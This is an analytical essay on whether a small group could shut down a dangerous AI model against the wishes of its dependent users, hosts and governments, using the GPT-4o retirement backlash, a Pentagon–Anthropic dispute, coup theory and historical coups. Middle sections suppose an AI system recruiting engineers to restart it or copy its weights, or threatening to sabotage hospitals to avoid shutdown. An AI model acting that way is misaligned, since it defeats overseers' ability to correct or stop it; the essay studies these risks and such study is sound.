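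Lai and a colleague read 1,482 English posts that carried the hashtag in the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and about 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all taking part in the discussion, so they help explain why people protested but not how many of ChatGPT's users felt the same way. Lai also argues that taking away users' choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about rights. Language about choice and language about rights tended to appear together in the posts, but this does not establish that one caused the other. Still, it seems plausible that people would resent a decision more if nobody had consulted them, as would be the case if a small group acted in secret.

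OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It tried again in 2026, giving about two weeks' notice before it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, although more than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep the model and some Chinese users wrote to the company's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

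By then OpenAI had improved the newer models that users could fall back on. It said that it had used the complaints to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise, and that most users had moved over. Its figure of 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o each day probably understates the remaining dependence, because it counts all ChatGPT users, including free users who could no longer choose that model. Even so, it would mean a hundred thousand people a day for every hundred million users. Developers could still use a version of GPT-4o through the API, but this did not satisfy everyone, since Wu records that OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT four days later.

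Wu collected 61,846 original posts under the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and the campaign continued after that. A Chinese report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), says that in October 2026 a supporter asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods. The supporter complained that OpenAI had retired the model as outdated but still considered it too valuable ever to release. If OpenAI published the weights, nobody could reliably shut GPT-4o down again. Defenders of a more dangerous model could make the same request, and only one person with access to the weights would have to agree.

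The reversal in August 2025 is limited evidence of what would happen in an emergency. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o in an ordinary product launch, and it gave up little by bringing the model back. Some people at the company had safety concerns, and Wu quotes one member of the technical staff who called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. But OpenAI was not claiming that keeping GPT-4o would lead to disaster. Executives who expected a disaster would have had much more reason to put up with the protests.

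### The dispute with the Department of Defense

A government can put far more pressure on a developer than its other customers can. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge barred the department from enforcing its directive because the measures appeared designed to punish the company.

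Kim counts Anthropic's refusal, a presidential ban and a military order to change systems as three shutdown mechanisms, all activated within nine days. Kim argues that all three failed because the system moved to other providers and networks and kept running. Calling these measures shutdowns is a stretch, because Claude kept serving its other customers throughout, and moving to another provider is how a fallback should work. If Kim's account is right, the department relied heavily on having a frontier model, but not necessarily on Claude.

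The order to change systems allows time for a transition, which the department would not need if it could stop using the system immediately. The length of that transition is a rough estimate, made by the people who know the work best, of how long it would take to replace the system safely. A small group that cut off the department without warning would leave it no time to do this. The group would also have to expect a much harsher response than a petition, since the department blacklisted Anthropic over a refusal that did not affect most of the department's uses of Claude.

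### Why dependents become defenders

Suppose a 30-day shutdown costs each of a million users $100 a day, even after they switch to the best fallback they can find. Their total loss is 1,000,000 × $100 × 30 = $3 billion. If the shutdown has a 0.3% chance of averting $1 trillion of harm, its expected benefit is also $3 billion (0.003 × $1 trillion). With any higher chance, the shutdown would be worth its cost on this simple measure.

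The people who lose from a shutdown are much easier to organise than the people who gain. Each user loses $3,000 and can see it in their accounts. If the trillion dollars of harm would have fallen equally on eight billion people, each would have lost $125. A 0.3% chance of avoiding that loss is worth about 38 cents, and very few people would write to a politician over that amount. Even if the chance were 3%, which would make the benefit ten times the cost, each person would have less than $4 at stake.

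The benefit also depends on a probability that nobody can measure to a tenth of a percent. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% will call the same shutdown a $2 billion mistake, and people losing $3,000 have a reason to prefer that lower estimate. They may believe it honestly, since a company that has used a model safely for two years has seen plenty of evidence that it works and no sign of the disaster.

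A better fallback would reduce both the cost of a shutdown and the opposition to it. If rival models offset 80% of each user's loss, the total cost would fall to $600 million, and a 0.06% chance of averting the harm would balance it. Each user would then lose $600 over the month, so fewer would fight to get the system back.

The Fable withdrawal partly fits this pattern. GitHub and GitLab removed the model without resisting, as one would expect when another model could do most of the same work. Amazon's behavior is harder to explain by its immediate losses, since it raised the alarm about a model it sold. It may have worried more about what attackers would do with the model than about losing sales. An institution that depends on a system has a reason to defend it, but may also have a great deal to lose if the system does harm.

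### Could a system win allies or bargain?

GPT-4o acquired thousands of defenders, apparently without trying to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how different GPT models respond to vulnerable users, cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A company may create defenders for its system as a side effect of making it pleasant to talk to, even if the system has no plan to win them.

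The claim that a system would recruit people on purpose is a forecast. The system would have to learn that somebody might shut it down, prefer to stay on, and work out whom to persuade. It might need only a few people, since a single engineer with the right credentials could restart a model or copy its weights, while a petition with 20,000 signatures failed to save GPT-4o in ChatGPT. An attempt to win over a few employees would also attract less attention than a public campaign, so it is worth watching for even though the evidence from GPT-4o concerns ordinary users.

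The claim that a system could bargain through the services it runs is also a forecast. In the simplest version, a system that schedules operations for a hundred hospitals warns its operators that patients will suffer if they stop it. If the warning is true, the system has only described the hospitals' dependence on it, not made a threat. Any hospital manager could make the same argument for keeping it running.

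A system that threatened to sabotage the hospitals would have a harder task. It could not carry out the threat once it was shut down, so it would have to arrange the damage beforehand, and its operators might discover this. The operators would also have to believe the threat. If they did, they would have to choose between immediate harm to patients and the risk of leaving a hostile system in charge of their care.

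Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a simple shutdown requires people to recognise the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and stop those components without creating an even greater hazard. Stopping them safely is much harder when the system runs essential services. Sienicki and Sienicki present such dangers as conditional and do not estimate how likely they are.

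They also describe a slower way to lose control, in which institutions delegate more and more decisions to AI until people can no longer realistically take them back. The system would not have to bargain, because no one could refuse it. Institutions can avoid this by keeping the ability to replace a system. The permanent loss of that ability is also a forecast, but the loss of skills and staff that would lead to it can begin in any ordinary company.

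### Do rival models keep dependence low?

Sceptics can point out that customers have many models to choose from and often switch between them easily. During a fault on 16 July 2026, up to 31% of requests to Fable 5 in GitHub's coding assistant failed, but users could avoid the problem by choosing another model or letting the software choose one (GitHub, *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe reported that Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, runs on a mix of models, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about half as much as Fable.

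Many customers do not need the most capable model. Gizmodo reported that businesses were choosing cheaper models over Fable 5 that were good enough for everyday tasks. Anthropic had planned to drop Fable from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, but in July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had left Anthropic little choice. If so, customers could switch to a competitor and were not locked in to Anthropic.

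This argument is good for the loss of one model at a time, but weaker when a developer's whole range is shut down, because everyone then needs a replacement at once. Willison notes that Anthropic's original plan came from concerns about computing capacity. A developer short of chips for its own customers may be unable to take on a large competitor's customers too. In the support desk example, the rival's model would still exist, but the company might have to wait weeks for access, and each further day of working by hand would cost it another $500.

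Fallbacks that look separate may also share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the number of backups matters less than what they rely on, and two rival models may run in the same company's data centres. Fallback models may also have the same dangerous ability. When Anthropic examined the report that led to the Fable order, it found that several other models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws. The company took this as evidence that the order was unnecessary. An official who thought the flaws were a serious danger could instead have concluded that the other models should be shut down too, which would have left customers without Fable or their fallbacks.

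Some customers have fewer alternatives than others. Mishcon de Reya observed that no British model could compete with Fable or Mythos, so a British company that wanted comparable capability had to choose among a few suppliers, mostly American. People who missed GPT-4o had plenty of other capable models available, but many did not consider any of them a replacement.

Customers who can easily switch to another system have less reason to fight a shutdown, which helps a small group. But if they switch to a rival's model that is equally dangerous, the shutdown will have averted very little harm. The group is in the best position when other models can do the system's useful work but lack its dangerous abilities.

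## Why does removing a ruler need other people's cooperation?

Engineers can stop a model's servers without asking anyone, but hosts, customers and officials may then try to restart them. People who plot against a ruler face a similar problem. If they lock up a president but the army stays loyal to him, he will soon be back in office. Political writers have asked for centuries why so many people obey so few, and their answers help show what a small group would need from others after a shutdown.

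### Obedience as the source of power

The French lawyer Étienne de La Boétie was still a student in about 1552 when he asked, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, why whole nations suffer under a tyrant who has only the power they give him. His remedy was for people to withdraw their consent. He argued that they rarely do because so many of them profit from the tyranny. He didn't think weapons explained it, since by his account the Roman emperors' own archers killed more of them than their guards saved. He thought a tyrant depends on five or six people who have his ear and share his plunder. Those six have six hundred who profit under them, and the six hundred have six thousand whom they place in provincial government and finance. Millions more are tied to the tyrant through them, until almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer to be free.

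La Boétie's numbers are rhetorical, but a frontier model's hosts, customers and users depend on it in similar layers. The main difference is that most of them get a useful service from the model, which is a more respectable reason to defend it than the courtiers he described had.

Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers depend on opinion alone, because the people they govern always have more force. This holds even for a despot. A Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

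Hume's "opinion" included the belief that the existing government is as good as any other that people could easily set up. A ruler is weaker when people have an attractive alternative, much as customers are less attached to a model when they have a good fallback. People may also believe that the ruler has a right to govern. Hume thought that fear mattered less than either belief, because one man can physically overpower only a few people. People fear a tyrant mainly because of "the presumed opinion of others", since each person expects the rest to obey. Modern theories of coups rely heavily on this idea.

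Gene Sharp, who studied nonviolent resistance, turned these observations into advice for people who want to bring a government down. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who help the ruler, those people's skills, habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment requires police officers willing to inflict it, and it works only if the people punished then start to obey.

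Sharp thought that people can remove a ruler only if large numbers of them refuse to cooperate and keep refusing after the government punishes them. They also need organised bodies, such as occupational groups, religious groups or city governments, because a ruler can deal with isolated individuals one by one. Three engineers who shut down a model are in a similar position to those individuals, because their employer can dismiss them, cancel their passwords and ask their colleagues to restore the service.

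However, a small group may not need active support from every institution that depends on the AI system. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* counts passive acquiescence as a form of consent, alongside active support. Most governments rely on a good deal of acquiescence, and a shutdown could too.

### The people a ruler cannot replace

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines La Boétie's half-dozen courtiers more exactly as the winning coalition, the people whose support keeps a ruler in office. They belong to a larger group, the selectorate, which contains everyone with a chance of joining the coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it included nearly every citizen, although each had only a tiny chance of joining the coalition.

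A ruler falls when members of his coalition defect to a rival and he cannot quickly replace them. The Soviet leadership had millions of possible substitutes, so it could easily replace a disloyal official. The size of the selectorate, relative to the coalition, also affects whether anyone defects. If a new ruler needs ten supporters and picks them at random from a thousand candidates, a defector has a 1% chance of being chosen, compared with 50% if the ruler needs five hundred. When the chance is low, supporters may stay loyal to a ruler they know governs badly, because defecting would mean giving up guaranteed privileges they are unlikely to regain.

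Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical results in the group's later book are biased because they leave out relevant variables. This is a serious objection to the book's claim that coalition size explains most of democracy's effects, but a much weaker one to the simpler point that a defection matters only if the ruler cannot replace the defector.

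Cloud hosts are in a similar position. If twenty companies have enough chips to run a model, a host that refuses to serve it will lose the business to one of the others, and users may hardly notice. If only two companies have enough chips, the developer cannot replace either of them at short notice. A small group seeking help from hosts should therefore start with those that would be hardest for the developer to replace.

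### When an institution should join

An institution that sympathises with a small group still has to decide whether to take its side. Let b be what the institution gains if it joins and the removal holds, and c what it loses if it joins and somebody reverses the removal. If it stays out, it gains and loses nothing. With a probability P that the removal holds, joining is worth Pb − (1 − P)c on average. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use a payoff of this form in their model of coups. It is positive when

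P > c/(b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 3, the institution should join only if it thinks the removal has more than a 75% chance of holding. At 70%, joining has an expected value of (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 3) = −0.2, so the institution should stay out even though it wants the removal to succeed.

The group can lower this threshold by offering more or by protecting those who join. If b rises from 1 to 3, or c falls from 3 to 1, a 50% chance is enough. Threatening those who stay out would also lower it. According to the abstract of *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026), undecided officers move early instead of waiting for others to take the risk, because the losers of a coup are often purged. If the institution loses 1 by staying out of a successful removal, the threshold falls from 75% to 3/(1 + 3 + 1) = 60%. Three engineers, unlike a government, usually can't make such threats.

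P depends on how many others join, and all of them are making the same calculation. Baker and colleagues describe a regime's strength as the share of possible participants who must take part to overthrow it. At zero or below, the coup is inevitable, and above one it is impossible even if everyone joins. In between, the outcome depends on how many join. Nobody knows the exact strength, so each possible participant estimates it and joins if the regime looks weak enough.

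When these estimates are very accurate, a participant on the borderline between joining and staying out cannot tell whether the others are slightly more or less optimistic, and so treats every level of participation from nobody to everybody as equally likely. If success requires a share s of the people to join, the participant puts the chance that enough will join at 1 − s. With b = 1 and c = 3, that chance has to be at least 75%, so people join only if s is 25% or less. If success required 30%, the attempt would fail, although everyone would have gained by joining together.

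Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments give only limited support to this kind of prediction. In some experiments, people behave more as if they think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. The 25% figure is therefore much less reliable than the general lesson that people may fail to remove a ruler they all want gone.

### Why plotters try to look certain to win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh concluded in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing. He had collected every coup attempt he could identify between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed officers who had been on both sides of coups in Ghana. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), he said that officers choosing a side want above all to avoid a civil war. Their safest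 choice is to join the side that everyone else is about to join.

In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) recounts that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They considered their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers, and chose the side that was more likely to win. An unpopular plot can therefore succeed where a popular one fails. Singh advises plotters who have seized a broadcasting station to announce that they have already won and that the important commanders are with them, rather than talk about the government's crimes. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook, and the announcement comes true if enough officers believe it.

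In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that the most important thing for a coup is "to appear to be inevitable". Senior generals can do this more easily than captains because they have better connections and more control over what other officers hear.

Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups, treats them more like battles, decided by speed, secrecy and tactical skill. Singh replies that both sides are reluctant to use their full strength because they want to govern the country, not ruin it, and that the losers usually surrender or flee. Still, force does seem to help. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed. That finding fits both views, because a captured leader can't command troops or go on television to show that he is still in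 charge.

Public opinion can be a poor guide to a coup's chances, although other writers treat a coup as a violent election that the plotters win if enough people share their grievances. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* had once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because polls showed that most citizens rejected military rule. After Singh responded, the reviewer conceded that such polls do not predict whether people will support a later coup. Grievances still affect the joining condition, because someone who badly wants a ruler gone has a larger b and will act on a smaller chance of success. They matter less when the consequences of a failed attempt would be severe.

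Orbach, a historian, accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, but in Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, soldiers' reverence for Hitler and the emperor limited what they would believe about a plot's chances. Orbach also doubts that plotters in a modern country can win with one broadcast, since their opponents have many other ways to reach the public. If Orbach is right, a claim of victory works only when it is believable, and people more readily believe that someone has won if they think that person is entitled to win.

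Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, reports that Singh counts a coup as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different. Anderson adds that legitimacy is usually the new government's long-run problem. For most shutdowns, a week is far too short a test. A group that looks certain to win might keep a model off over a weekend, but customers who are losing money every day will soon want to know why it was shut down.

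### How one hesitation can stop everyone

The sociologist Mark Granovetter devised a simple way to see how much depends on the order in which people join. It can be applied to ten institutions, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others that must have joined before it will. The first has a threshold of 0, the second 1, and so on up to 9. The first institution joins unprompted, which meets the second's threshold. The second then joins, which meets the third's, and this continues until all ten have joined.

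If the second institution's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first still joins, but no others follow because each is waiting for at least two to join. The same increase later in the sequence would keep far fewer institutions from joining.

| Change to the ten thresholds | Institutions that join |
|---|---|
| None (0, 1, 2 … 9) | 10 |
| Second institution waits for 2 others instead of 1 | 1 |
| Sixth institution waits for 6 others instead of 5 | 5 |
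| Tenth institution waits for 10 others instead of 9 | 9 |

The average threshold is 4.6 in each of the last three rows, up from 4.5. A survey of the institutions' attitudes would therefore find almost no difference between the group in which everyone joins and the group in which only one does. Yet after a failed removal, people would naturally conclude that hardly anyone had supported it.

The group can fix this by persuading only the second institution to commit beforehand. Two institutions will then have joined, and the rest will follow if they know about it. A group that approaches ten institutions separately and in secret may hear from nine that they would join if others did, and still get none of them to join. Announcing the first few commitments together would work much better, but it would also warn anyone who wanted to prevent the shutdown.

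### Where the comparison with AI holds

The theory applies well to hosts, customers and governments that could bring a model back, because what each of them does depends on what it expects the others to do. A company that expects the model to return on Monday will keep its software as it is and complain until then. If it expects the model to stay off, it will move to a fallback and soon have less reason to complain, which can help the shutdown last.

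Hosts face a harder version of the problem because a complete shutdown requires all of them. In the earlier example of five hosts, a host on the borderline would consider any number of the others complying, from zero to four, equally likely, so it would see only a 20% chance that all four would comply. It should therefore comply only if c/(b + c) is at most 0.2, which means that its loss from a failed attempt is at most a quarter of its gain from a successful one.

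This may help explain why Fable's hosts acted so quickly, since they had very little to lose if someone later reversed the withdrawal. A host that helped three disowned engineers could lose its contract with the developer and face claims from its customers, so it would need to be much more confident that the shutdown would last.

Singh's advice about announcing victory is less useful to engineers shutting down an AI than to generals staging a coup. An officer may have no way to find out during a coup which regiments have changed sides, but a customer who hears that every host has stopped serving a model can send it a request and see whether it responds. It is much harder to check whether the model will stay off, so any bluff would have to be about whether the shutdown will last.

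### Where it fails

A ruler's power consists largely of other people's obedience, so he can lose it when they wrongly believe he has already fallen. An AI model runs on servers, and if someone cuts the power to all of them, it stops, even if every customer and minister believes it is still running. A group with access to every server would not have to persuade anybody at that moment, which would put it in a much stronger position than plotters who have captured a palace but still need the army to obey them.

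The same fact makes a shutdown easier to reverse than the removal of a president. A deposed president can return to power only if enough soldiers and officials obey him again, whereas a model can run again if just one host has a copy of the weights and enough chips.

Once a model is off, however, the people who want it back have to act, and they may run risks by doing so. An engineer who restarts it without permission might gain 1 if her superiors approve and lose 3 if they dismiss her, so she should do it only if she is more than 75% sure they will approve. The joining condition now favours the small group, provided that the group has some authority over her. But if the chief executive orders the restart, she risks almost nothing by obeying.

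### If AI does the work of officials and soldiers

All of these theories assume that a ruler needs people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human work. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI took over most of their work, strikers would have much less leverage. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies' profits would also have little reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, if each institution chose AI whenever it was cheaper or better than a human worker.

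Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few people could deliberately end a ruler's dependence on other people's cooperation. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him could ignore strikes and civil disobedience, and could eventually replace the allies who had helped him. La Boétie's tyrant would no longer need his six courtiers or the six hundred under them. Forethought is forecasting what would be possible with AI far more capable than the systems of 2025 and widely deployed in governments and armies.

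A much smaller amount of automation could weaken the comparison for shutdowns. At present, a host needs engineers to restore a model by loading its weights and directing traffic to it, and those engineers may refuse. If AI agents did this work, an executive could have the model restarted even if the engineers refused. If the agents obeyed the small group, it would also need fewer colleagues to carry out the shutdown.

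Forethought recommends, among other safeguards, that developers make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around security controls. A system built this way could refuse an executive's unlawful order to restart a dangerous model, but it could also refuse to help three engineers who had the passwords but no authority to shut the model down.

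## What happened when small groups removed rulers without wider support?

About half of the coup attempts since 1950 succeeded, if success means holding power for a week. But plotters usually act when they expect others to go along with them, so their record is a poor guide for a small group that tries to stop a powerful system without expecting such support. Many plotters also failed to get what they wanted, even when the ruler never came back.

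### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define an attempt as an illegal and open effort by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the chief executive, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Success rates were similar in most regions, ranging from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia. Europe had only 12 attempts, of which four succeeded.

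More recent coup attempts have succeeded more often. In Powell and Thyne's data, 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards succeeded, and allAfrica counted 11 successful military takeovers in Africa and five failures between 2020 and December 2025. These numbers are small enough that a few different outcomes could change the success rate considerably.

Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They considered judging success by whether the plotters had installed a government of their choosing, but plotters' real aims are hard to establish because nearly all claim to act for freedom and democracy. A coup can therefore count as a success even if, in the second week, the plotters lost everything they wanted.

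Some earlier researchers counted only coups by the armed forces. Powell and Thyne also count coups by civilians in government, because politicians often start a coup alone and the army decides later whether it will work. In 1962, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Leaving out failed attempts like his would make coups look more successful than they are. A director or engineer trying to shut down an AI system without allies at the cloud hosts is in much the same position.

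The success rate also depends on whether researchers count plots that never reached an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of their attempts, but the rate falls to 41% if conspiracies count as failures. Powell and Thyne leave conspiracies out because the press misses many of them and governments invent others to justify arresting their opponents. Both choices are reasonable, but neither list can include plots that nobody discovered. Powell and Thyne's figures may also change, since they announced in August 2026 that they were preparing substantial revisions.

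### The selection problem

Failed plotters often go to prison or die, so people who expect to fail have a strong reason not to try. Qi (2024) argues in *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts* that the expected outcome therefore strongly influences whether anyone attempts a coup. A longer version of the study, *coups and regimes*, counts 491 attempts from 1950 to 2023 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about 4%. Coup attempts are rare but succeed about half the time, which Qi takes as a sign that plotters choose their moments carefully.

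As a hypothetical example, suppose a thousand groups are considering a coup. A hundred have quietly learned that the main commanders will not stop them, which gives them a 50% chance of success. The other 900 have no such assurance and a 5% chance. If only the hundred act, about 50 will succeed, and observers will see a 50% success rate. If all thousand acted, about 95 would succeed (50 + 45), a rate of 9.5%. A group without the commanders' assurance that relied on the observed 50% rate would overestimate its chances tenfold.

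Qi also suggests that plotters want at least an even chance before they act. This follows from the joining condition, P > c/(b + c), if the gain from success equals the loss from failure, which Qi assumes because nobody can measure either. The observed success rate of 49.9% is only weak evidence for this. If every plotter insisted on at least a 50% chance and judged it correctly, some would have had much better odds, and the average would be well above 50%. Qi acknowledges that plotters' own estimates may differ from the results, and that some people attempt a coup because they fear the ruler is about to destroy them. Plotters can also misjudge their chances, as in Venezuela, where Qi's table lists 13 attempts and no successes.

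Rulers also influence which plots get started. Powell's later study, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, considers two ways they protect themselves. Some divide their forces into rival bodies, which makes it hard for soldiers to organise a plot. Others spend heavily on the army, which should make officers less willing to rebel but better able to win if they do. A ruler who spends heavily on the army might face few coups but lose to a high share of them, because only determined, well-equipped officers would try.

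People who want to stop an AI system in an emergency may have less choice about when to act. If they think a disaster is days away, they cannot spend six months sounding out the hosts, so they may be more like the 900 groups than the 100.

### What assassinations changed

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) reduces the selection problem by comparing assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. It covers 298 attempts on the lives of national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader are often in trouble already, so comparing them with calm ones would be misleading. But once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies depends a lot on luck. In November 1939, for example, a carpenter's bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left.

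Jones and Olken concentrate on attempts in which the assassin used the weapon. If luck decided whether the leader died, countries whose leaders were killed should on average have been much like countries whose leaders survived, so any later difference is probably an effect of the death. They found that a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt on one failed. Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions.

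Thirteen extra transitions to democracy for every hundred autocrats killed is a large effect, given that the success of an attempt can depend on the path of a bullet. Even so, most of the killings did not cause a transition to democracy. Some of the difference between successful and failed attempts may come from the failures, since an autocrat who survives can use the attempt as an excuse to arrest his opponents.

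The estimate also applies only to countries where someone tried to assassinate the leader. Luck may determine whether an attempt succeeds, but attempts do not occur in random countries. Many assassins acted alone and had no plan for governing afterwards. Jones and Olken measured what happens when a country suddenly loses its leader, not a small group's chance of taking control.

### The plot against Hitler

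On 20 July 1944, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg carried a bomb into a meeting at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. He was chief of staff of the Replacement Army, which trained and held troops inside Germany, and his job brought him within a few feet of Hitler. He had time to arm only half of his explosives, and a heavy table shielded Hitler from much of the blast. The bomb killed four people, but Hitler had only minor injuries.

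The next stage of the plan depended on soldiers who knew nothing of the plot. Valkyrie was an official set of orders under which the Replacement Army would put down unrest in Germany. The conspirators planned to announce that Hitler was dead, issue the orders as if they were routine, and let obedient officers occupy Berlin and arrest the SS. But the conspirators in Berlin lost about three hours because they could not find out whether Hitler had died.

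When the orders finally went out, people started telephoning to check them. General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Replacement Army, called headquarters and heard that Hitler had survived. He refused to take part, so the conspirators locked him up. Major Otto Ernst Remer was sealing off the government district with his battalion when Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, put him through to Hitler. Remer recognised Hitler's voice and turned his men against the plot. Officers loyal to Hitler freed Fromm, who had Stauffenberg and three others shot around midnight. The attempt had lasted about 12 hours. A cloud host could just as easily check an engineer's request to shut down an AI system.

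In Paris, the military governor was part of the conspiracy, and his troops arrested more than a thousand members of the SS and security police that evening with little trouble. He released them after the German commander in the west learned that Hitler was alive and refused to go on with the coup.

Historians disagree about whether the plot would have worked if the bomb had killed Hitler. Hans Mommsen described the conspirators as a resistance without the people, and few ordinary Germans would have defended them. But soldiers had sworn their oath to Hitler personally, and his death would have released them from it. The events of that evening cannot settle the question, because many of the officers who refused to help had just heard that he was alive. Ian Kershaw argues in *The End* (2011) that the failure strengthened the regime, because many Germans rallied to Hitler and the Nazi Party tightened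 its hold on the army.

The plot is also an exception to the rule that plotters act when they expect to win. Henning von Tresckow, another of its leaders, urged Stauffenberg to go ahead even if the attempt was bound to fail, so that the world would know some Germans had tried. This is a moral argument for killing tyrants, and people who accept it have very little use for a success rate when deciding what to do.

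### Three removals that others reversed

#### Berlin, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch succeeded at first. Germany's new republican government had ordered a naval brigade of right-wing volunteers to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz refused to accept the order, and on 13 March the brigade marched into Berlin. The putsch's political leader, a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp, declared himself chancellor. Most senior army officers would not fight for the putsch, but they also refused to fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected ministers fled.

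Kapp occupied the ministries but could not run them. Senior civil servants ignored his instructions, and central bank officials refused to give him money without an authorised signature. The trade unions called a general strike that as many as 12 million workers joined, leaving Berlin without trams, gas, electricity or newspapers. Kapp gave up on 17 March and later fled to Sweden.

Writers sympathetic to the labour movement have usually credited the strike. Gene Sharp also used the case as a model of how to resist a coup without weapons. Others put more weight on the officials' refusal or on Kapp's poor preparation. These causes are hard to separate because they all operated within the same four days. The generals' neutrality let Kapp into the chancellery, but it clearly was not enough, because he still needed clerks, bankers and power workers to do their jobs.

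#### Moscow, August 1991

The men who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev already ran most of the Soviet state. They included his vice-president, his prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB, the security service. They confined him to his holiday villa in Crimea on 18 August and announced the next morning that he was ill. They sent tanks into Moscow but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then the largest Soviet republic.

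Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called for a general strike. State television showed him there on the evening news, and large crowds gathered to protect the building. Officers of the KGB's special forces refused to storm it. The defence minister ordered his troops out of the city on 21 August, and Gorbachev returned that night. Powell and Thyne code the coup as a failure because Gorbachev was out of power for only three days.

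This was the only case outside Ghana that Naunihal Singh studied in detail, and he blames the plotters for letting everyone see that they had not yet won. Brian Taylor, another political scientist, gives more importance to the Soviet army's traditions. In his view, many officers thought it was not their place to decide who governed and did not want to shoot civilians. Both explanations can be true, because an officer who already dislikes his orders will look for signs that he can safely ignore them.

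In both cases, the heads of the army and the security service joined the plot, but not all of their subordinates followed. A small group that persuaded the chief executives of every cloud host might have the same problem if the engineers disagreed.

Gorbachev returned, but his authority never recovered, and the Soviet Union broke up in December. The plotters had acted to stop a treaty that would have given the republics more power, but they probably hastened the breakup they feared.

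#### Caracas, April 2002

On 11 April 2002, a huge march against Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, headed for his palace, and gunfire in the streets killed 19 people. Senior officers withdrew their support that night and detained him. The country's highest-ranking general announced on television that Chávez had resigned. The next day, Pedro Carmona, who led the main business federation, swore himself in as president.

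Carmona had many allies at first, including trade union leaders who had marched against Chávez, but he lost them within hours. His first decree dissolved the National Assembly and dismissed the Supreme Court. This alarmed officers who had wanted Chávez gone but had not agreed to abolish the other branches of government. Chávez's attorney general said on television that the president had never resigned. Paratroopers at Maracay, west of the capital, rejected the new government. Crowds from the poorer districts surrounded the palace, and the presidential guard retook it. Chávez returned early on 14 April, about two days after his arrest.

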